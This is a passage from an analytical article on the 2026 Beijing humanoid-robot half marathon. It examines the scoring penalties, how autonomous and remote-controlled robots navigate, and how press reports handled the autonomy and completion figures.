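They do fit the stricter penalties that Yang reported in December, because according to CCTV, the 2025 penalties started at ten minutes for replacing a robot and did not cover battery changes.

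The penalty for a replacement rose from 10 to 15 minutes, while the leading robots became three times as fast. The penalty therefore grew from about 6% of the winning time in 2025 to about 30% in 2026, and a team could no longer use a replacement and expect to win.

The battery rule was much milder. Banxing's seven battery changes divide the course into eight stretches of 2.6 km on average, and its crew used almost every supply station. The stations were probably about 2.5 km apart, so a robot that could reliably run that far on one charge could avoid the penalty. A larger battery would mean fewer stops but more weight for the legs to support. A robot running at 7 metres per second loses only 140 metres during a 20-second change, plus whatever it loses in slowing down and starting again, so even a fast team might reasonably have preferred a small battery and a stop or two.

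An invented breakdown shows how the parts of the formula combine. A remote-controlled robot running at 5 metres per second breaks a knee joint after 15 km, 50 minutes into its run. The crew takes three minutes to put a backup robot in its place and start it. The backup covers the remaining 6.1 km at the same speed, in 20:20, so the team's net time is 1:13:20. Its adjusted time is

1:13:20 × 1.2 + 15:00 = 1:28:00 + 15:00 = 1:43:00.

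An autonomous team with the same breakdown would have an adjusted time of 1:28:20. In this case, remote control adds 14:40, almost as much as the 15:00 added for the backup robot.

The crew might also have kept the damaged robot going. If it could still manage 3 metres per second, it would need about 34 minutes to finish the course, against a little over 23 for the backup, including the changeover. The backup would save ten and a half minutes, which is less than the 15-minute penalty even when multiplied by the remote-control factor of 1.2, so the team would do better to let the damaged robot continue. In general, a first backup is worth using only if it saves an autonomous team more than 15 minutes, or a remote-controlled team more than 12:30, because each minute a remote-controlled robot spends on the road counts as 72 seconds.

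### When a slower autonomous run wins

Without penalties, an autonomous robot beats a remote-controlled one if it takes less than 1.2 times as long, so its average speed must be more than five-sixths of the other robot's. For example, a remote-controlled robot that averages 6 metres per second finishes in 58:36, which is adjusted to 1:10:20. An autonomous robot beats that adjusted time if it averages more than 5 metres per second.

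The remote-control coefficient added more minutes the longer a robot ran. It added 9 minutes and 40 seconds to the Jueying Chitu team's time. Banxing's remote-controlled robot ran for just under 2 hours and 50 minutes, so the coefficient added about 34 minutes, nearly as much as the penalty for using two backup robots. Above a net time of 75 minutes, the rules penalised a team more for steering its robot than for replacing it once.

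Xinhua gave the robots' cut-off as 3 hours and 40 minutes but did not explain whether it applied to net or adjusted time. If it applied to adjusted time, remote-controlled robots had to finish within 3:03:20. Net time seems more likely, since a cut-off normally exists so that the roads can reopen.

The coefficient also gave autonomous teams room for mistakes. Suppose two robots run at 5 metres per second, one under remote control and the other autonomously. The remote-controlled robot runs without trouble, but the coefficient adds 14 minutes to its net time. The autonomous robot could fall nine times, wait 90 seconds for its crew each time and still rank higher, if the judges added no penalty for the falls. This gave teams whose navigation software mostly worked a strong reason to use it.

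The weighting did not help a robot that could not finish. Banxing's autonomous entry, for example, had failed to complete the qualifying race. A team in that position could use remote control and expect a poor but certain result, or run autonomously and risk having no result.

The rules also created an odder incentive if taking over the controls during the race moved a team into the remote-control category. If an autonomous robot on course for a one-hour finish began drifting towards a barrier in the last kilometre, an operator who steered it away for ten seconds would add 12 minutes to the result. If the operator did nothing and the robot hit the barrier and fell, the crew might have it running again in 90 seconds. The team would then get a better result by allowing the crash, though it might have to pay for repairs.

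Xinhua wrote that about 40% of teams adopted autonomous navigation "to achieve better results". That motive is plausible, but Xinhua quoted no team as saying so, and some teams would have chosen autonomy anyway because they had come to test or sell navigation software. The other 60% accepted the coefficient, which suggests that many doubted their software could finish the race, or could do so less than 20% slower than an operator.

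Honor's Lightning offers the best available comparison, because the same model ran in both categories. The three autonomous Lightnings on the podium took between 4% and 10% longer than the Jueying Chitu team's remote-controlled one. If those differences came mainly from the steering, multiplying remote-controlled times by 1.2 added at least twice the penalty needed to make autonomy worthwhile for a Lightning team. The differences may have had other causes, such as a fall or different tuning, and four runs are too few to separate the causes. For a team like Banxing, 1.2 was evidently not enough to make autonomy the better choice, so a single multiplier could hardly have suited both teams.

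### Why 1.2?

The Beijing Municipal Government said the coefficient was meant to encourage autonomy, but officials did not explain how they chose its value. A coefficient of 1.1 or 1.5 would fit that aim just as well.

The organisers had time to revise the provisional coefficient. They could have compared autonomous and remote-controlled runs in the qualifying race or the night rehearsal and set it to match the typical gap. No published account describes such a calculation, and the coefficient did not change, so it may simply have been a round number.

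The rules let teams race without autonomy for a penalty of a fifth of their time. This was softer than some of the official language. In December, according to Yang, an E-Town official told reporters, "Autonomy is no longer optional." The organisers could change the penalty for the next race, on 18 April 2027. When they opened registration in August 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government notice left details of the rules for later.

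### The comparison with the human record

All four net times in the table are faster than Jacob Kiplimo's record of 57:20. The champion beat the record by 6 minutes and 54 seconds, or 12%, and the Jueying Chitu team's robot beat it by 9 minutes and 1 second.

The remote-controlled robot's adjusted time of 57:59 is slower than the record, but the coefficient used to adjust it is meant for ranking robots against one another. Net time is the right figure for comparing a robot with a person, and the remote-controlled robot had the fastest net time of the day. Most headlines about the record used the champion's time instead, which has the advantage that the champion, like Kiplimo, ran without anyone steering it.

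All four of these robots were Lightnings, so their times are weak evidence about humanoid robots in general. The Tiangong Ultra that Zhou saw finish in 1 hour and 15 minutes was more than seven minutes slower than Zhao Haijie, who won the men's race in E-Town in 1:07:47, but faster than Wang Qiaoxia, who won the women's race in 1:18:06. Banxing's robot was slower than many amateur runners. Zhao's time is in one respect a better comparison than Kiplimo's record, because he ran the same route as the robots on the same morning. The champion robot was more than 17 minutes faster than Zhao.

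Battery changes weaken the comparison with Kiplimo's run, but less than they might seem to, because the net time includes the stop and human runners also take in energy at drinks stations. However, a drink replaces only a small part of the energy a runner uses, while a fresh battery restores a robot's whole supply in seconds. A robot that changes batteries can carry a smaller one and run faster than if it had to store enough energy for 21 km. The fairest comparison would be with a robot that finished on the battery it started with.

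A robot's net time can be compared with a human record only if one machine ran the whole way. With a backup robot, two machines would share the distance as a relay, and the 15-minute penalty for this would not show in the net time. The champion cannot have used a backup, because a 15-minute penalty would have put it behind the other three robots in the table.

Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) and The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) both describe the winner hitting a barricade, falling and needing staff to help it up, although other accounts conflict over which Lightning this was. If it was the champion, the 50:26 includes its time on the ground, and it would have been faster without the fall. But it would also have needed the staff's help to beat the record, and might not have finished without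 it, whereas a human runner who trips can usually get up alone.

Rodney Brooks, emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, rejected the comparison and told Scientific American that the race was a publicity stunt, "like when they used to have horses racing cars". He pointed to the support crews, the vehicles and the mapped course, and said that people who run a marathon "don't know where the track is".

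The last of these is a weak objection to the finishing time. Elite road runners also race on a closed, marked course that they can inspect beforehand, and nobody thinks less of their times for it. A map matters a great deal when judging the robot's navigation but very little when judging its speed. The point about horses and cars is harder to answer, because a machine with motors doesn't tire as a body does, and there was never a reason to expect human running speed to limit it.

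The record is still a convenient measure of how far the hardware has come. Yanran Ding, an assistant professor of robotics at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that motors had long been good enough for short runs, but that cooling was the bottleneck over longer distances. Lightning has a liquid-cooling system that circulates more than four litres a minute, according to The Next Web. Its motors had to keep it running at around 7 metres per second for 50 minutes without overheating, whether a person or a program was steering.

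## How a robot steers itself, or is steered, over 21 kilometres

A robot that navigates for itself has to set a new forward speed and turning rate many times a second for the whole race. Each time, its software takes in sensor data, estimates where the robot is, compares that position with a planned path, and sends the new speed and turning rate to the locomotion policy.

No team from the April half marathon appears to have published a full account of its control loop. The best substitute is Inami and colleagues' description of the Unitree G1 they raced at the August games. The robot ran on a flat indoor athletics track rather than the E-Town course. Its longest race was 1,500 metres, a fourteenth of a half marathon, and it averaged 3.2 metres per second in that race, less than half the champion's speed in April.

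The G1 placed 13th of 74 in the 100 metres, in 24.3 seconds. It was tenth of 44 in the first round of the 400 metres, in 1:55.93, before its fall in the semifinal. In the 1,500 metres it came seventh of 35 in 7:43.89, last of the seven robots that finished.

### Sensing the lane

The team put a camera on the G1's head and added a computer to process its 15 images a second. They preferred a camera to a laser scanner because they would have little time for tuning on site. A neural network found the lane lines in each image. The team had trained it mainly on 3,000 frames that a person recorded in 30 outdoor stadiums while running with an action camera. They added 300 artificial frames of the indoor venue, made from a computer replica of the track.

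As the G1 ran the races, its head rolled from side to side by 2.0 to 3.3 degrees (root mean square), so a straight lane seemed to swing in the camera image with every stride. Software using the uncorrected images would keep steering to correct for this apparent movement. The team therefore used the camera's motion sensor to estimate how far each image had rotated, and rotated it back before detecting lanes.

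A camera that tilts up or down causes a different error, because software can use the height of a point in the image to judge its distance. Suppose that a camera is 1.2 metres above the road and a bend begins 18 metres ahead. The line of sight to the bend slopes down by 3.8 degrees. If a knock has tilted the camera down by one degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the slope seems to be only 2.8 degrees, and the software places the bend 24.4 metres away. (The G1 also measured depth directly, which gives some protection against this.)

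A tilted camera may have caused the semifinal fall. The robot had fallen in practice that morning, and Inami and colleagues suggest that this bent the camera mount. The lanes would then have converged at a different height in the image than in the training frames, which could have caused errors in the network's output. The team could not verify this, but they added a correction for camera tilt before the 100 metres two days later, and the robot finished that race.

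### Estimating position

The network sometimes missed a lane line, or another robot hid it. To fill these gaps, the software stored recent detections on a small map of the ground and fitted a curve to each line, up to 18 metres ahead. A detection from a second ago is useful only with odometry, an estimate of how far the robot has moved since then.

Odometry is fairly easy for a walking robot. One foot is always on the ground, and if it doesn't slip, the angles of the leg joints show how the body is moving over it. A running robot has both feet in the air for part of every stride. While the G1 ran, its built-in position estimate advanced too slowly, at only about 1 metre per second. Inami and colleagues infer that the software still treated a foot as planted just after it had left the ground. A foot in the air swings forward relative to the body, so treating it as planted makes the body seem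 to move backwards.

The team wrote a replacement that treats a foot as planted when it is within 2 cm of its lowest recent height, and relies on motion sensors alone while both feet are in the air. Over a 400-metre lap of a practice track, it measured 377 metres, or about 0.94 of the actual distance. At the games the ratio was about 0.90, though that figure also includes errors in the robot's line and heading.

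An error of this size did little harm on the track, because the robot steered by lane lines a few metres away and the software soon discarded old detections. Over a half marathon, the same 6% error would leave the robot's distance estimate almost 1.3 km short by the finish. If it relied on distance alone, it would brake for most of the bends long after reaching them. A robot that uses a stored map therefore needs something to correct the drift, such as satellite positioning or landmarks that its sensors can recognise.

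Olkin and colleagues used a laser scanner instead of a camera in their outdoor runs with a G1 robot. Their software combined the scans with motion-sensor data to estimate the robot's position and heading ten times a second. This method doesn't depend on painted lines or daylight, but its errors build up over a long distance unless the software compares the scans with a map.

### Following the path and braking for bends

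Soon after the start, the software planned a path on the track by taking the nearest lane line to the robot's right and shifting it towards the middle of the lane. Then, a hundred times a second, it took a point on this path 6 metres ahead and calculated how sharply the robot had to turn to reach it.

If the point is too close, the robot reacts to every small error and weaves, and if it is too far away, the robot cuts corners. Looking six metres ahead gave the G1 almost two seconds' warning in the 1,500 metres. At 7 metres per second, the same distance gives less than one second, and the robot would have to look about 13 metres ahead to get the same warning. That would make it more likely to cut corners on a course with turns close to 90 degrees.

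The G1 did not have to slow down for the track's curves. On a road with sharper turns, a fast robot may have to, and then the range of its sensors matters. Suppose it runs at 7 metres per second, detects the road 18 metres ahead and has to enter a bend at 5. The G1's software never lowered its target speed by more than 1.0 metre per second squared. At that rate, slowing down takes

(7² − 5²) / (2 × 1.0) = 12 metres,

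which leaves 6 metres, or less than 0.9 seconds, to detect the bend and start braking. The one-degree camera tilt in the earlier example would use up all of this margin, since it made the bend seem 6.4 metres further away than it was.

A map can remove this time pressure. If the software stores the position of every bend and has a good estimate of the robot's position, the robot can start braking long before its camera or scanner detects the turn. But a large error in that estimate would make it brake in the wrong place.

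The parts of the loop update at different rates, and the table shows how far a robot running at 7 metres per second travels between updates. The laser rate comes from Olkin and colleagues and the other rates from Inami and colleagues, although neither team's robot ran that fast.

| Part of the loop | Updates per second | Distance between updates at 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Position from laser scans | 10 | 70 cm |
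| Camera images | 15 | 47 cm |
| Locomotion policy | 50 | 14 cm |
| Path following | 100 | 7 cm |
| Joint motor control | 1,000 | 0.7 cm |

Sensing is by far the slowest part. Between one camera image and the next, the path-following software has to steer six or seven times using old lane information and the odometry's estimate of how far the robot has moved.

### Carrying out the command

The locomotion policy doesn't follow commands exactly, and the errors grow with speed. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Noetix Robotics, a competitor in the 2025 half marathon, studied this on a humanoid 1.8 metres tall. They found that above about 4 metres per second, the impact of each foot twists the torso, so the measured turning rate swings back and forth with every stride.

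Engineers usually train a policy to turn by rewarding it for matching the commanded turning rate at every instant. At high speed, though, the torso has to swing to balance the legs, so the policy loses reward for a movement it needs and either slows down or stops turning. Huang and colleagues instead based the reward on the direction in which the whole body travelled, which changes much more slowly.

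They compared the two rewards in simulation, with a commanded speed of 6.5 metres per second and a turning rate of 0.35 radians per second. A robot that followed both commands exactly would run in a circle with a radius of 18.6 metres. The policy with the new reward leaned 13 degrees into the turn and ran in a circle with a radius of 24.2 metres. The policy with the usual reward stayed nearly upright and hardly turned, running in a circle with a radius of 146.7 metres. With the new reward but other network designs for processing recent sensor data, the circle was about twice as wide or the robot fell.

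Even the best policy turned about 23% more slowly than commanded. Without correction, the robot would be two metres outside its intended line after about three seconds on a bend with a radius of 18.6 metres. The path-following software therefore has to detect this error and command a sharper turn, rather than rely on a single command worked out from a map.

A lighter version of the same robot ran 100 metres on a real track in 14 seconds. Its average speed of 7.14 metres per second was close to the champion's speed over 21 kilometres in April. At top speed, its hip and knee joints were at about 99% of their torque limits, which left very little strength for recovering from a stumble. In simulated tests with the strongest pushes used in training, the policy recovered every time at 5.5 metres per second, but at 6.5 metres per second it recovered from only 72% of sideways pushes and 56% of backward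 ones. Lightning's motors may have had more in reserve, but when any robot is near its limits, a bump that is harmless at one speed can cause a fall at a slightly higher one.

Heat also limits speed. Before Inami and colleagues modified their G1, its motors overheated and shut down after about 50 metres, and the robot fell. They added metal plates to carry heat away and trained the policy to use less hip torque. They also wrote a limiter that lowered the target speed once any joint's motor electronics passed 120°C, which took effect 22.1 seconds into the 100 metres. In April, Banxing's engineers controlled heat manually by slowing their remote-controlled robot to 3.6 metres per second, but the G1 shows that an autonomous robot can manage its own temperature.

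### A person in place of the planner

Under remote control, a person takes over the sensing, the planning and the choice of speed and turning rate. The locomotion policy has to handle commands both from a person, who may hold a stick still for several seconds, and from a program, which makes constant small corrections. Olkin and colleagues prepared their policy for this by training it on fixed commands and on commands that continually corrected the robot's heading and sideways position.

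A person recognises a lane much better than a camera and a neural network do, and doesn't need odometry to follow a closed road. But an operator in a vehicle behind the robot sees its back and whatever part of the road it doesn't hide, and may find it hard to judge how far the robot is from the next bend. Video from the robot's own camera would help, but accounts of the race don't mention any. The screen on Banxing's controller showed battery level and joint temperatures, so its engineers presumably steered by watching the robot itself.

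The operator's commands contain very little information. Banxing's robot ran at a preset speed but still had to get round 22 bends. The Xinmin Evening News did not explain how the engineers steered it, though they presumably sent a turning rate from the same controller.

Every command arrives late. A person needs perhaps a quarter of a second to react to something, and the radio link and the robot's computer add to this. Suppose the total is 0.3 seconds. At 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h, the robot covers

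7 × 0.3 = 2.1 metres

in that time. If the operator reacts only when the robot reaches a right-angle bend, the whole turn happens 2.1 metres too far along the road, and the robot comes out of it 2.1 metres closer to the outer barrier. At Banxing's 4 metres per second, it would be 1.2 metres.

A skilled operator can allow for a constant delay by starting the turn early, but an unpredictable one is harder to handle. If the delay varies between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds, the robot may start turning anywhere within a 2.8-metre stretch, and the operator can't tell where. Corrections on a straight road also become unstable. The operator sees the robot drifting left and steers right, sees no change yet and steers further right, and the robot then swings across the lane.

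The teams have not published their remote-control delays. The only figure comes from besthub.dev, a weak source, which reports that a dedicated 5G network from China Unicom had "millisecond-level latency". If this is accurate, the network delay hardly mattered, since a robot running at 7 metres per second covers only 7 cm in 10 milliseconds. Most of the delay would have come from the reactions of the person steering. The Beijing Municipal Government said the organisers had offered teams communication support, but its announcement does not specify a network or a delay.

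Losing the signal would be more dangerous than a short delay. If a robot keeps executing its last command, it travels 7 metres in one second without a signal, turning at whatever rate the operator last sent. That may be harmless on a straight road but not in the middle of a bend. Engineers can program the robot to slow down when commands stop arriving, though even a brief interruption would then slow it down. It isn't clear what the April teams did.

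Despite any control delay, the Jueying Chitu team's remotely controlled Lightning averaged 7.3 metres per second, faster than any autonomous robot on the podium. Its operator evidently anticipated the bends. A human operator also has an advantage in unusual events, such as when a robot has fallen ahead and its crew is standing around it, because the software may never have been trained on such situations.

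### What the teams disclosed in April

The most detailed public information about navigation in April comes from a supplier, the satellite-positioning company Qianxun (千寻位置). It told 环球网 that more than two-thirds of the teams in the autonomous category had its equipment on their robots. The equipment uses BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, but Qianxun's correction service reduces the error to centimetres. Wu Liang, who manages the company's robotics partnerships, said that a robot whose position estimate shifts can run off course or even hit the fence.

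Satellite positioning can correct the drift in odometry because its own errors don't build up with distance. It can also give a heading if the robot carries two antennas. Qianxun claims a heading accuracy of 0.1 degrees with the antennas one metre apart, but few robots have shoulders that wide. With the antennas 40 cm apart, the same precision in measuring their positions gives about 0.25 degrees, which is still good enough to follow a road.

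Satellite signals fail under trees and beside tall buildings, and the course had at least one tree-lined avenue. Qianxun says the signal was easy to lose on the course, and describes a combination of BeiDou, laser scanners and motion sensors as the mainstream approach for humanoids outdoors. One customer, Xing Boyang, chief technology officer of the national innovation centre that built the robot Linglong (灵龙), credited Qianxun's equipment with making positioning reliable, though specifically "in open spaces". Qianxun had a commercial interest in promoting its equipment, and it gave no figures for how often positioning failed during the race.

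Qianxun also supplied all of the more than 300 robots, including those under remote control, with shoulder badges that sent their position, speed and distance to the timing system. A photograph of a satellite receiver on a robot's shoulder is therefore not evidence that the robot was navigating for itself. Autonomous robots may also need a data link, if only to receive satellite corrections. In *一年时间，谁给机器人喂了“科技猛药”*, a report in the newspaper 科普时报, 季 (2026) cited industry insiders who listed low-latency communication among the things that made autonomous running possible.

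Honor disclosed little about how Lightning navigated. Gasgoo's *HONOR Robots Win Half-Marathon, Supply Chain "Steps Into the Spotlight"* reports that the Chinese company Hesai supplied Lightning's laser scanner, the JT128, a small model with a field of view wider than a hemisphere. Such a scanner could detect barriers and other robots, and its readings could be matched against a stored map, but the article doesn't establish that Lightning used it for either purpose. The article also attributes "self-perception and navigation capabilities" to the autonomous version without explaining them.

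It is also not public whether Lightning used cameras, satellite positioning or a map of the course. Qianxun said its customers included several leading robot companies but did not name Honor. Orbbec (2026) announced that its stereo camera was on the first humanoid Honor showed, which danced and did a backflip at the MWC trade fair. Those tasks make different demands from a half marathon, so the announcement is not evidence about Lightning's equipment. After the race, Du Xiaodi, an Honor engineer who represented the champion team, told 环球网 about Lightning's 95 cm legs, liquid cooling and motors, which explain its speed but not how it found its way.

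The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, also called X-Humanoid, was even less specific about its Tiangong Ultra. 环球网 reported that the robot finished in 1 hour and 15 minutes, fully autonomously and with no human intervention, but did not describe its sensors or maps. Near the end of the race, a Tiangong Ultra with the same finishing time made an S-shaped swerve to overtake another robot. This was probably the same machine. If so, its software planned the pass, which would be the best public evidence from the race of an autonomous robot reacting to a moving obstacle.

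Unitree does not appear to have disclosed anything in April about how its robots navigated. A photograph caption in 季's report identifies an H1 that the 北S team entered as autonomous. The team may well have added its own navigation system, as Inami and colleagues did with their G1, in which case Unitree would have had little to disclose. It is therefore risky to credit a manufacturer with a team's navigation just because the team used its robot.

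Xingzhe Taishan (行者泰山), a robot from one of the smaller teams, based in Shandong, had run an earlier 1,500-metre event with a broken arm. For the half marathon, its team added what 环球网 called "ears" and "eyes" and improved its obstacle avoidance. From early March, the robot ran a half marathon on real roads every day. DIGITIMES wrote that the autonomous robots in general used vision and "AI-based mapping" to locate themselves, which could mean that they built maps as they ran or carried maps made earlier.

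### Is following a known route real autonomy?

The organisers offered to map the course for every team but did not publish the format of the maps. A map could be as simple as a list of points along the middle of the lane, each with a target speed, which a robot with centimetre-level positioning could follow. It could also be a three-dimensional laser scan of the whole route, which a robot could compare with its surroundings. Either would save a team a lot of work, but no team is on record as having used the organisers' map.

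Alan Fern, the Oregon State University professor who had doubted the value of the 2025 race, told Scientific American that the 2026 robots met the definition of autonomy "for that particular task". He called this "specialized autonomy" and compared the robots to early self-driving cars that could follow a lane. He thought a more interesting test would be for a robot to cross a crowded market in a place it had never been, without hitting anyone. Rodney Brooks said the race demonstrated nothing useful because it showed "no safety at all".

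The technical papers give some support to Brooks's point about safety. A robot running at 7 metres per second needs 24.5 metres to stop if it slows at the G1's limit of 1.0 metre per second squared. Even if it can brake three times as hard, it needs about 8 metres, which is too far in a crowd. Olkin and colleagues' robot ran at only around 2 metres per second when it dodged obstacles outdoors. Nothing published about the April race shows that its fastest robots could have avoided a child who climbed over the barrier.

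Even a known, fenced route is difficult at this speed and over this distance. The champion ran for 3,026 seconds. At 15 camera images a second, its software would have had to process about 45,000 images, and if it had badly misread one in every 10,000, it would have made four or five serious errors. A map doesn't help if the robot has lost its position, and it doesn't show how the robot will respond to a command. A robot that runs wide on dry asphalt may run wider on loose ground, and the software has to correct for the difference within a second or two.

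The 1,500 metres in August gives some idea of the difficulty. Of the 35 entrants, 28 did not finish, even though the race took place on a flat indoor track with painted lanes, an easier setting than a city road. However, Inami and colleagues don't explain why the others failed. Heat limited their own robot's speed in every event, and if heat also stopped the others, the result is evidence about motors rather than navigation.

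Much of the reply has this weakness, because distance and rough ground mainly make a race physically harder for the robot, whereas Fern and Brooks were talking about how much it can work out for itself. TechRepublic's *China's Robot Half Marathon Was More Than a Stunt* (2026) takes a middle position that fits the evidence better, calling the progress in autonomy real but narrow. It also points out that failures can't be hidden in a public 21-kilometre race as they can in a polished demonstration.

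Jonathan Hurst, who worked with Fern on an earlier running robot and later co-founded Agility Robotics, thought the critics expected too much too soon. He compared them to people looking at the first cars and complaining, "It doesn't fly." But his own company has spent much of the past two years getting one humanoid to work safely in a warehouse, which suggests that faster running won't solve the separate problem of moving safely among people.

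The organisers could find out how much the autonomous robots depend on advance mapping by keeping a kilometre or two of the next course secret until the morning of the race. They could then compare how the robots run there with how they run on the part they know.

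## How many robots ran and finished autonomously

Of the 102 teams in the April race, 18 finished with robots that navigated for themselves and 29 finished under remote control, according to *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026). The article's only source for these figures is "official data". It was first published in Global Times as *Humanoid robot breaks human half-marathon record* (2026).

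That is the closest thing to an original source. The Beijing Municipal Government's race-day account names the champion but doesn't give the number of robots that finished, and no full list of results appears to be on the open web. The figures are at least consistent. Adding 18 and 29 gives the article's 47 finishers, and 47 of 102 is 46%, which fits its completion rate of "over 45 percent".

### Robots, teams and entries

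The largest figure in the coverage, more than 300, is the number of registered robots, many of which were presumably backups that never ran. If each of the 102 teams registered one robot and the two permitted backups, the total would be 306.

A completion rate of 16% (47 finishers out of 300 robots) would count every unused backup as a failure. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) describes people running alongside "more than 100 humanoid robots", which is the number of teams and roughly the number of robots that started.

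The Next Web reported 112 teams instead of 102. With 112 teams, the completion rate would be 42%, not the reported "over 45 percent", so 102 fits the finishing figures better. Perhaps 112 teams registered and ten withdrew, or one of the numbers is a typo.

On 24 March, before the race and two weeks after registration closed, the Beijing Municipal Government announced that autonomous navigation teams made up 38% of the field. That is 39 of the 102 teams, which leaves 63 under remote control.

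Later reports give similar shares. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), a market research firm's commentary published four days after the race, still gives 38%, 李 gives nearly 40%, and Xinhua gives about 40%. These figures may all come from the same count of registrations. If so, they don't account for teams that changed category after a bad qualifying race or never reached the start.

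Some reports apply the percentage to robots instead of teams. 李 applies it to both in one article, and BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) refers to almost 40% of "the racers". This causes no problem if the percentage covers only the robots that started. Applying it to all 300 registered robots would give about 120 autonomous robots, three times the number of autonomous teams.

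### The "nearly half" claim

Several outlets, including the technology site Singularity Hub, reported that nearly half of the robots ran autonomously. The wording seems to come from Reuters. The Express Tribune (2026) printed the sentence "nearly half of the robot entrants navigated the tougher terrain autonomously", and Human Progress quoted the same passage and credited it to Reuters. The sentence includes no source for the figure.

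Fox News (2026) attributed "nearly half" to the organisers. But *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS, attributes a figure of about 40% to Beijing E-Town. The Chinese reports based on the organisers' figures also give 38% or about 40%. Fox News may have had a separate statement from the organisers, but it more likely combined the Reuters wording with the Associated Press attribution.

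The highest figure in the Chinese coverage comes from Yang and Li, who wrote that more than 40% of teams competed autonomously. They may have rounded carelessly, or the share may have risen slightly by race day. For example, if five remote-controlled teams had withdrawn, 39 of the remaining 97 teams would have been autonomous, or just over 40%. Reaching 48% would take 21 such withdrawals, and nobody reported anywhere near that many.

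Reuters' "nearly half" is an exaggeration. Half of the 102 teams would be 51, but the official share of autonomous teams gives 39, or 41 if "about 40%" is the better figure. Reuters may have rounded up, or confused the autonomous share with the completion rate, which was nearly half.

The claim became less accurate as other outlets rewrote it. Nation Thailand's *China's humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race* reports that nearly half of the entrants *completed* the course autonomously, but only 18 of the 102 teams did, or about 18%.

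### Completion rates

If 39 teams started in the autonomous category and 63 under remote control, the two completion rates are almost identical:

18 / 39 = 46.2% and 29 / 63 = 46.0%.

This result assumes that the 38% share from March still held on race day and that all 102 teams started. The organisers have not published the number of starters in each category. The result is sensitive to the share, as the table shows.

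| Share of teams that were autonomous | Autonomous teams that finished | Remote-controlled teams that finished |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 18 of 39 (46%) | 29 of 63 (46%) |
| 40% | 18 of 41 (44%) | 29 of 61 (48%) |
| 48% ("nearly half") | 18 of 49 (37%) | 29 of 53 (55%) |

The "nearly half" claim would make the autonomous robots look less reliable, because it means more starters but still only 18 finishers, and so more failures.

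Teams switching category could also change the completion rates. If five of the 39 autonomous teams had lost confidence in their software and entered under remote control instead, the rates would be 18 of 34 (53%) for autonomous teams and 29 of 68 (43%) for remote-controlled teams. Autonomy would then look like the safer choice.

The 18 autonomous finishes may include some by backup robots and some by robots that crews had picked up after a crash, which BGR notes was allowed.

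Even so, the completion rate was higher than in 2025, when six of 20 teams finished, or 30%. Yang and Li mention a new record for the completion rate, but this was only the second race, so setting a record only meant beating 2025. The improvement may have been larger. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune, counted four finishers out of 21 within the 2025 time limit, or 19%. The 2026 cut-off was 20 minutes shorter, so if all 47 finishers met it, 19% is the fairer 2025 figure to compare against.

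### What equal rates would mean

Teams chose their own category, and stronger teams may have been more likely to choose autonomy, so the two rates of 46% don't show that software navigated as reliably as people did. A team with sturdy hardware and months of testing could risk autonomy, while a team struggling to keep its robot upright had good reason to leave the steering to a person.

An invented split of the field shows how this could hide a real disadvantage.

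| | Autonomous teams that finished | Remote-controlled teams that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Strong teams | 18 of 30 (60%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Weak teams | 0 of 9 (0%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| All teams | 18 of 39 (46%) | 29 of 63 (46%) |

Here autonomy lowers the chance of finishing for strong and weak teams alike, but the overall finishing rates are equal because most of the autonomous teams are strong. The autonomous teams could also have been weaker than the others. Some university groups may have entered the autonomous category because they study navigation, with robots that were mechanically worse than average. Equal rates would then understate how well the software did.

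The groups are also so small that chance could affect the comparison. Even if the organisers had assigned teams to categories at random and the method of steering made no difference, the two completion rates could easily have differed by 10 percentage points, and a gap of up to 20 would not have been very surprising. The rates could therefore look about equal even if the method of steering made a moderate difference in either direction.

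On the same assumptions, 34 of the 63 remote-controlled teams did not finish. Some operators no doubt steered badly, but most of these failures probably had other causes, such as falls, overheating or broken parts. Autonomous robots can fail in these ways too, so it would be wrong to blame navigation for all 21 autonomous teams that dropped out.

Few of the failures seem to have happened at the start. Tao and colleagues saw nearly all the robots set off steadily, whereas many had struggled to balance at the start a year earlier. Fox News reported that some robots stumbled at the start and others veered into barriers. Veering into a barrier looks more like a steering problem, but it also happens under remote control, and no published account sorts the 55 unfinished runs by cause.

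### Two autonomous robots with different results

Tiangong Ultra's 1-hour-15-minute run was one of the best-documented autonomous finishes outside the top three. Colombia One's *Born to Break Records* also gives this time, which is less than half the robot's winning time in 2025.

环球网 described the run as free of human intervention, but it's unclear from the report whether this rules out physical help or, as journalists also use the phrase, only steering. If it rules out both, the robot ran 21 km autonomously and unaided, without a battery change, which was presumably rare.

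Unitree's H1 was much faster in the qualifying race. The company announced that the robot had run a winding 1.9 km course autonomously in 4 minutes and 13 seconds, according to the Hangzhou government's *Unitree's humanoid robot breaks human 1,500-meter world record* (2026). At an even pace of 7.5 metres per second, the robot would have passed 1,500 metres in about 3:20. Huang Jiawei, Unitree's marketing director, compared the run with the human record for that distance.

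That comparison is reasonable, since the robot ran further than 1,500 metres. Extending the pace to a half marathon gives

253 × 21,097.5 / 1,900 ≈ 2,809 seconds, or 46:49,

which would have beaten every Lightning, including the remote-controlled one. On race day, however, the H1 was not among the leaders. BGR reports that a Unitree robot left the half marathon on a stretcher, and this was probably an H1.

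The qualifying run is good evidence that the H1 could find its way round bends at high speed, at least for four minutes. It is weak evidence of endurance, because the course was only 9% of the race distance and even Banxing's robot could run further than that on one charge. Unitree does not appear to have explained what went wrong in the race, so the use of a stretcher is not evidence of a navigation failure.

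According to press accounts, Honor's Lightning robots took the first six places, though Honor's publicity celebrated only the top three. Each entrant could field at most three teams with the same model, so at least two organisations must have entered Lightnings, unless the organisers treated different versions as separate models.

The 18 autonomous finishes may also represent fewer than 18 independent navigation systems. At least three of the finishers were Lightnings, and their teams may have shared navigation software as well as hardware. The number of different systems is unknown.

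### The Guinness claim

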